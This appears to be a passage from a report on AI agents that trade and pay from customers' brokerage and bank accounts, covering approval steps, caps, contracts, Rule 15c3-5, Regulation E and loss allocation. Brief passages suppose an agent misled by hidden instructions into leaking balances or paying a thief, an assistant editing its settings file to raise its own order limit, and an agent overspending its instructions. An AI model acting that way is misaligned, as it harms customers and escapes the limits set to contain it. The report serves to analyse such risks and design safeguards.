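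SoFi (2026) contrasts its product, Composer, with agents that continuously make trading decisions. Composer's AI helps the customer write fixed rules, and ordinary software then trades by those rules. A customer who reads the rules can know in advance what the strategy will do in any market. But SoFi also advertises more than 2,000 strategies written by other users. A customer can look at a strategy's past performance and deploy it within seconds. Even if all 2,000 were worthless, about 100 would, through luck alone, show results that a worthless strategy has only a 5% chance of achieving.

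| Service | What a person approves | Separate account | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robinhood, its own agents | Each trade, by default | Required | The money in the account |
| Robinhood, outside agents | The connection, and trades if the customer requires it | Required | The money in the account |
| Public | Each strategy | None described | None described |
| SoFi Composer | Each strategy | None described | Whatever the strategy's rules contain |
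| Coinbase for Agents | The connection, and orders in some AI apps | Optional | Per order and per 24 hours, if the customer sets them |
| Webull, hosted | Each order | None, the customer selects existing accounts | None described |
| Webull, on the customer's computer | The connection | None described | $10,000 and 1,000 units per order, by default |

### How well the limits contain a mistake

Robinhood's main limit is the amount the customer deposits in the agent's account. When Robinhood (2026) launched the service on 27 May, agents could trade only shares, and Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* excludes bets on falling prices. An agent that doesn't borrow can therefore lose no more than the account holds. The deposit will be a weaker limit once Robinhood adds options and futures, as it plans to, because some of these trades can lose more than the customer invested. The separate account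 restricts only trading, so an outside agent can still read the balances and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts, and it might disclose them if hidden instructions misled it.

Coinbase lets customers cap each order while keeping a large balance. Its servers enforce the caps, so neither the agent nor a prompt can change them. If a cap applies to an order and Coinbase can't determine the order's value, it refuses the order. Citigroup's trading software lacked this safeguard.

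Coinbase doesn't cap an agent's orders unless the customer sets a cap, and at launch it described caps as coming soon. Caps don't apply to closing a position or converting one currency into another. A customer can confine an agent to a separate portfolio only for ordinary crypto trading. To let it trade American futures, which can be much riskier, the customer has to give it access to the main portfolio.

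Coinbase's agents can't withdraw money, but they can pay listed data providers up to 5 USDC at a time. If a customer tells the agent to spend at most 20 USDC on research, Coinbase does not enforce that limit.

Webull's local software also limits the size of each order, but its listed settings include no daily cap, so ten orders at the default maximum could total $100,000. The customer can add an allowlist of shares. These settings are stored on the customer's computer, and Webull warns that an AI assistant may be able to read a settings file in the assistant's workspace. An assistant that could also edit the file might raise its own order limit.

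Robinhood notifies the customer after every trade and lets them disconnect the agent with one tap. Disconnecting it can prevent further mistakes but does not undo the first one. A customer who finds an unwanted purchase three hours later can sell the shares only at the current price.

### What the contracts leave to the customer

Robinhood's customers assume all risk for their agents' orders, and the company says it does not supervise or audit outside agents. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) notes that Robinhood treats an agent's investment decisions as the user's own. Robinhood also promises that its support staff can compare a customer's request with the agent's actions and help resolve disputes. It does not explain how staff would see a request typed into another company's app, or what the customer could recover after accepting all the risk.

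Public's contract is especially protective of the company. Public accepts no liability for damage related to "content", which includes the AI's interpretation of the customer's instructions. For other direct losses, it pays at most what the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months. A customer who had paid $120 could recover no more than $120 of an $8,000 loss caused by an error. These limits apply only as far as the law allows. Customers must also cover Public's losses and legal costs from claims that arise from their use of the service.

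Composer's *Terms of Service*, written before SoFi bought the company, exclude liability for trading losses. Webull makes users of its local software solely responsible for verifying orders before execution. Coinbase makes customers solely responsible for reviewing and authorising trades, although ChatGPT may place an order before the customer sees its details.

The Securities Investor Protection Corporation covers up to $500,000 per customer if a broker fails and assets are missing, but Finder points out that this protection does not cover an unwanted trade at a solvent broker.

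The brokerage industry's self-regulator, FINRA, expects firms to supervise their AI tools, but it did not write its rules with customers' outside agents in mind. In June, the House Financial Services Committee asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) whether a broker's duties still apply when a third party's AI places the trade. Finder found no public reply.

### The limits that brokers must enforce

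American regulators dealt with automated trading long before language models. Some brokers used to let clients' programs send orders to exchanges under the brokers' names without checking the orders first. In 2010 the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, which requires a broker with direct access to a market to check orders before they reach it.

The broker must set a credit or capital limit for each customer, and its software must block orders that would exceed the limit. It must also reject orders that look like errors because of their price or size, or because they duplicate earlier orders. The SEC generally requires the broker to keep direct and exclusive control of these checks, but it does not prescribe dollar amounts or require anyone to approve individual orders.

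Knight Capital's loss on 1 August 2012 shows why the checks have to be automatic. Knight, then one of the largest traders of American shares, had installed new software but missed one of its servers. Old code on that server kept sending orders to the market because it did not register that the customers' orders were already complete. Knight bought and sold huge numbers of shares that nobody had ordered, and lost hundreds of millions of dollars in less than an hour. People could not realistically have approved each order, because the server sent orders much faster than anyone could read them.

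In 2013 the SEC fined Knight in the agency's first enforcement case under the rule. Knight had set a limit for the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but had not connected it to software that would stop trading. It also did not compare the orders leaving its system with those that had come in. Automatic emails had mentioned the error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff did not act on them.

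### Whether those limits protect the customer

A broker's limits protect the broker from customers who can't pay for their trades and the market from a flood of mistaken orders. They also help the customer when the same error threatens the customer, the broker and the market. For example, if an agent submits the same order 1,000 times, a check for duplicates could save the customer's money.

Many errors put only the customer at risk. Suppose a customer with $20,000 in cash asks an agent to invest $500 in a large company, and the agent invests $5,000 instead. The broker has no reason to block the order, because the customer can pay for it and its size is ordinary for that company's shares. A customer-set cap of $500 per order would block it.

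Frequent trading can also cause a large loss even if no single order is unusual. If an agent buys and sells with the whole $20,000 twenty times a day, and each round trip costs 0.05% because buyers pay slightly more than sellers receive, the customer loses about 1% a day. After 20 trading days, the account would have lost more than $3,600 even if share prices had not moved. Checking that the customer can pay for each order would not catch this, but a limit on daily trading volume or total losses would.

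Rule 15c3-5 is still a useful model for customers' limits because the broker enforces its limits where the agent can't change them. Brokers that already check every order could probably add a customer's own cap at little cost. But the rule may not bind the company whose app the customer uses, because many retail brokers send orders through other firms with direct market access. It also does not cover ordinary bitcoin trading.

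### Agents inside bank accounts

Some bank customers connect an agent to their account by giving it their login details. Axios reported in late October 2026 that American banks had detected signs of agents acting inside customers' accounts. According to Blaze Media (2026), many of these agents appeared to have valid logins that customers had given them, while others seemed to have entered without permission.

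The investor David Sacks argued that most of this activity was credential sharing rather than cyberattacks, though it might break banks' rules that people must log in themselves. He wanted banks to support agents through connections that customers can limit and revoke, starting with read-only access. A separate connection would also help the bank tell an agent from a thief, which is hard when both use the customer's password.

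Blaze Media reports that Wells Fargo and Citi hold customers responsible for mistakes made by AI agents they let into their accounts. Ally Invest's *Customer Agreement* applies such a term more broadly, stating that customers who give any third party access do so at their own risk.

According to Kiplinger, American Express is the only credit card provider that promises to cover registered agents' mistakes. Aaron Painter, whose company Nametag sells identity checks, told Kiplinger that banks otherwise hold the customer responsible for an authorised agent's purchases. Kiplinger compares this to lending someone a card. This broadly fits federal credit card law, which treats a charge as authorised if the person using the card appeared to have the owner's permission. A customer can still dispute a charge for goods that never arrive, whoever placed the order.

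### How Regulation E treats shared access

Regulation E is the federal rule on electronic payments from consumers' bank accounts, including debit card purchases. It limits a customer's loss from an unauthorised transfer, which is one that someone else makes without actual authority and that doesn't benefit the customer.

If a customer gives someone a card, password or other means of access, that person's transfers do not count as unauthorised until the customer tells the bank that the person no longer has permission. This applies even if the transfers exceed what the customer allowed.

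Suppose a customer gives an agent their bank login to pay a $90 electricity bill, and it pays $900. If the law treats the agent like a friend to whom the customer lent a debit card, Regulation E does not entitle the customer to a refund from the bank. The customer would have to notify the bank to regain protection against later payments, and disconnecting the agent in the AI app would not be enough.

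Banks can't use their contracts to increase a customer's liability for transfers that are unauthorised under Regulation E. A clause about customers' agents should therefore make no difference if a thief's agent breaks into the account. If the customer supplied the password, the clause mostly repeats the regulation.

The law is less clear when hidden instructions lead a customer's agent to pay a thief. Under the official commentary on Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorised if the thief obtained the means of access through fraud or robbery. The customer could argue that deceiving the agent amounts to obtaining access through fraud. The bank could reply that the customer gave the password to the agent, which made the payment, and that the thief never had it.

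It is also unclear who legally made such a payment. Regulation E refers to a "person", which includes companies but does not obviously include software. A court might treat the agent's provider as the person to whom the customer gave access, or treat the agent as a tool and the payment as the customer's own. The customer would probably bear the loss from an ordinary mistake either way, but if the agent was hijacked, liability could depend on which view the court took.

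Regulation E generally does not cover share purchases through a broker, so it would not help customers whose agents make bad trades.

### Who should bear the loss

The main argument for leaving the loss with customers is that they choose the agent, write the instructions and decide how much money to risk. Refunds could also encourage one-sided bets. If a $1,000 trade is equally likely to gain or lose $100, a customer who could always recover a loss by saying that the agent had misunderstood would make an average profit of $50 at someone else's expense.

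But if customers bear every loss, the company that decides when to ask for their approval has too little reason to ask. With the figures from the earlier example of a wallet's approval threshold, asking about an irreversible $1,000 payment prevents an average loss of 80 cents and takes 25 cents' worth of the customer's time, so the customer benefits. The agent's provider saves nothing by asking and might lose the customer to a competitor that interrupts less.

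The provider is often in the best position to prevent a misunderstanding. It can see the instruction and the resulting action, and correcting the model helps every user. If it had to pay for mistakes, it would gain the whole 80 cents from asking about the $1,000 payment. It might also ask about a $10 payment, even though asking prevents less than one cent of loss and takes 25 cents' worth of the customer's time. Competition would discourage this somewhat, since customers can leave an agent that keeps interrupting them. Some agents also have no provider able to pay. Lobstar Wilde, for example, ran on software its owner had set up himself.

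Banks and brokers can enforce caps, recognise suspicious recipients across many accounts and spread losses among their customers. But they often can't see what the customer asked the agent to do. If they had to cover every mistake, they would probably require their own approval step or refuse agents they didn't know. American Express avoids some of this risk by covering only registered agents, which also gives providers a reason to register their agents.

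If customers become liable whenever they press "approve", a company can shift losses to them by requesting approval, even when the preview is too poor for them to notice a mistake. It could send 50 requests a day to a customer who has stopped reading them, and use the approvals as a defence. Approval should therefore make the customer liable only if the preview clearly showed what was wrong.

The fairest way to divide losses depends on what failed. Customers should bear the market losses on trades they asked for, while a bank or broker should pay if it fails to apply a cap it agreed to enforce. The agent's provider should pay when the agent doesn't follow a clear instruction. If a customer asks for $500 of a company's shares, the agent buys $5,000 and the price falls by 10%, the customer would bear $50 of the loss and the provider $450. The provider would then have a financial reason to check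 with the customer when an order differs from the request, and less reason to check when it matches.
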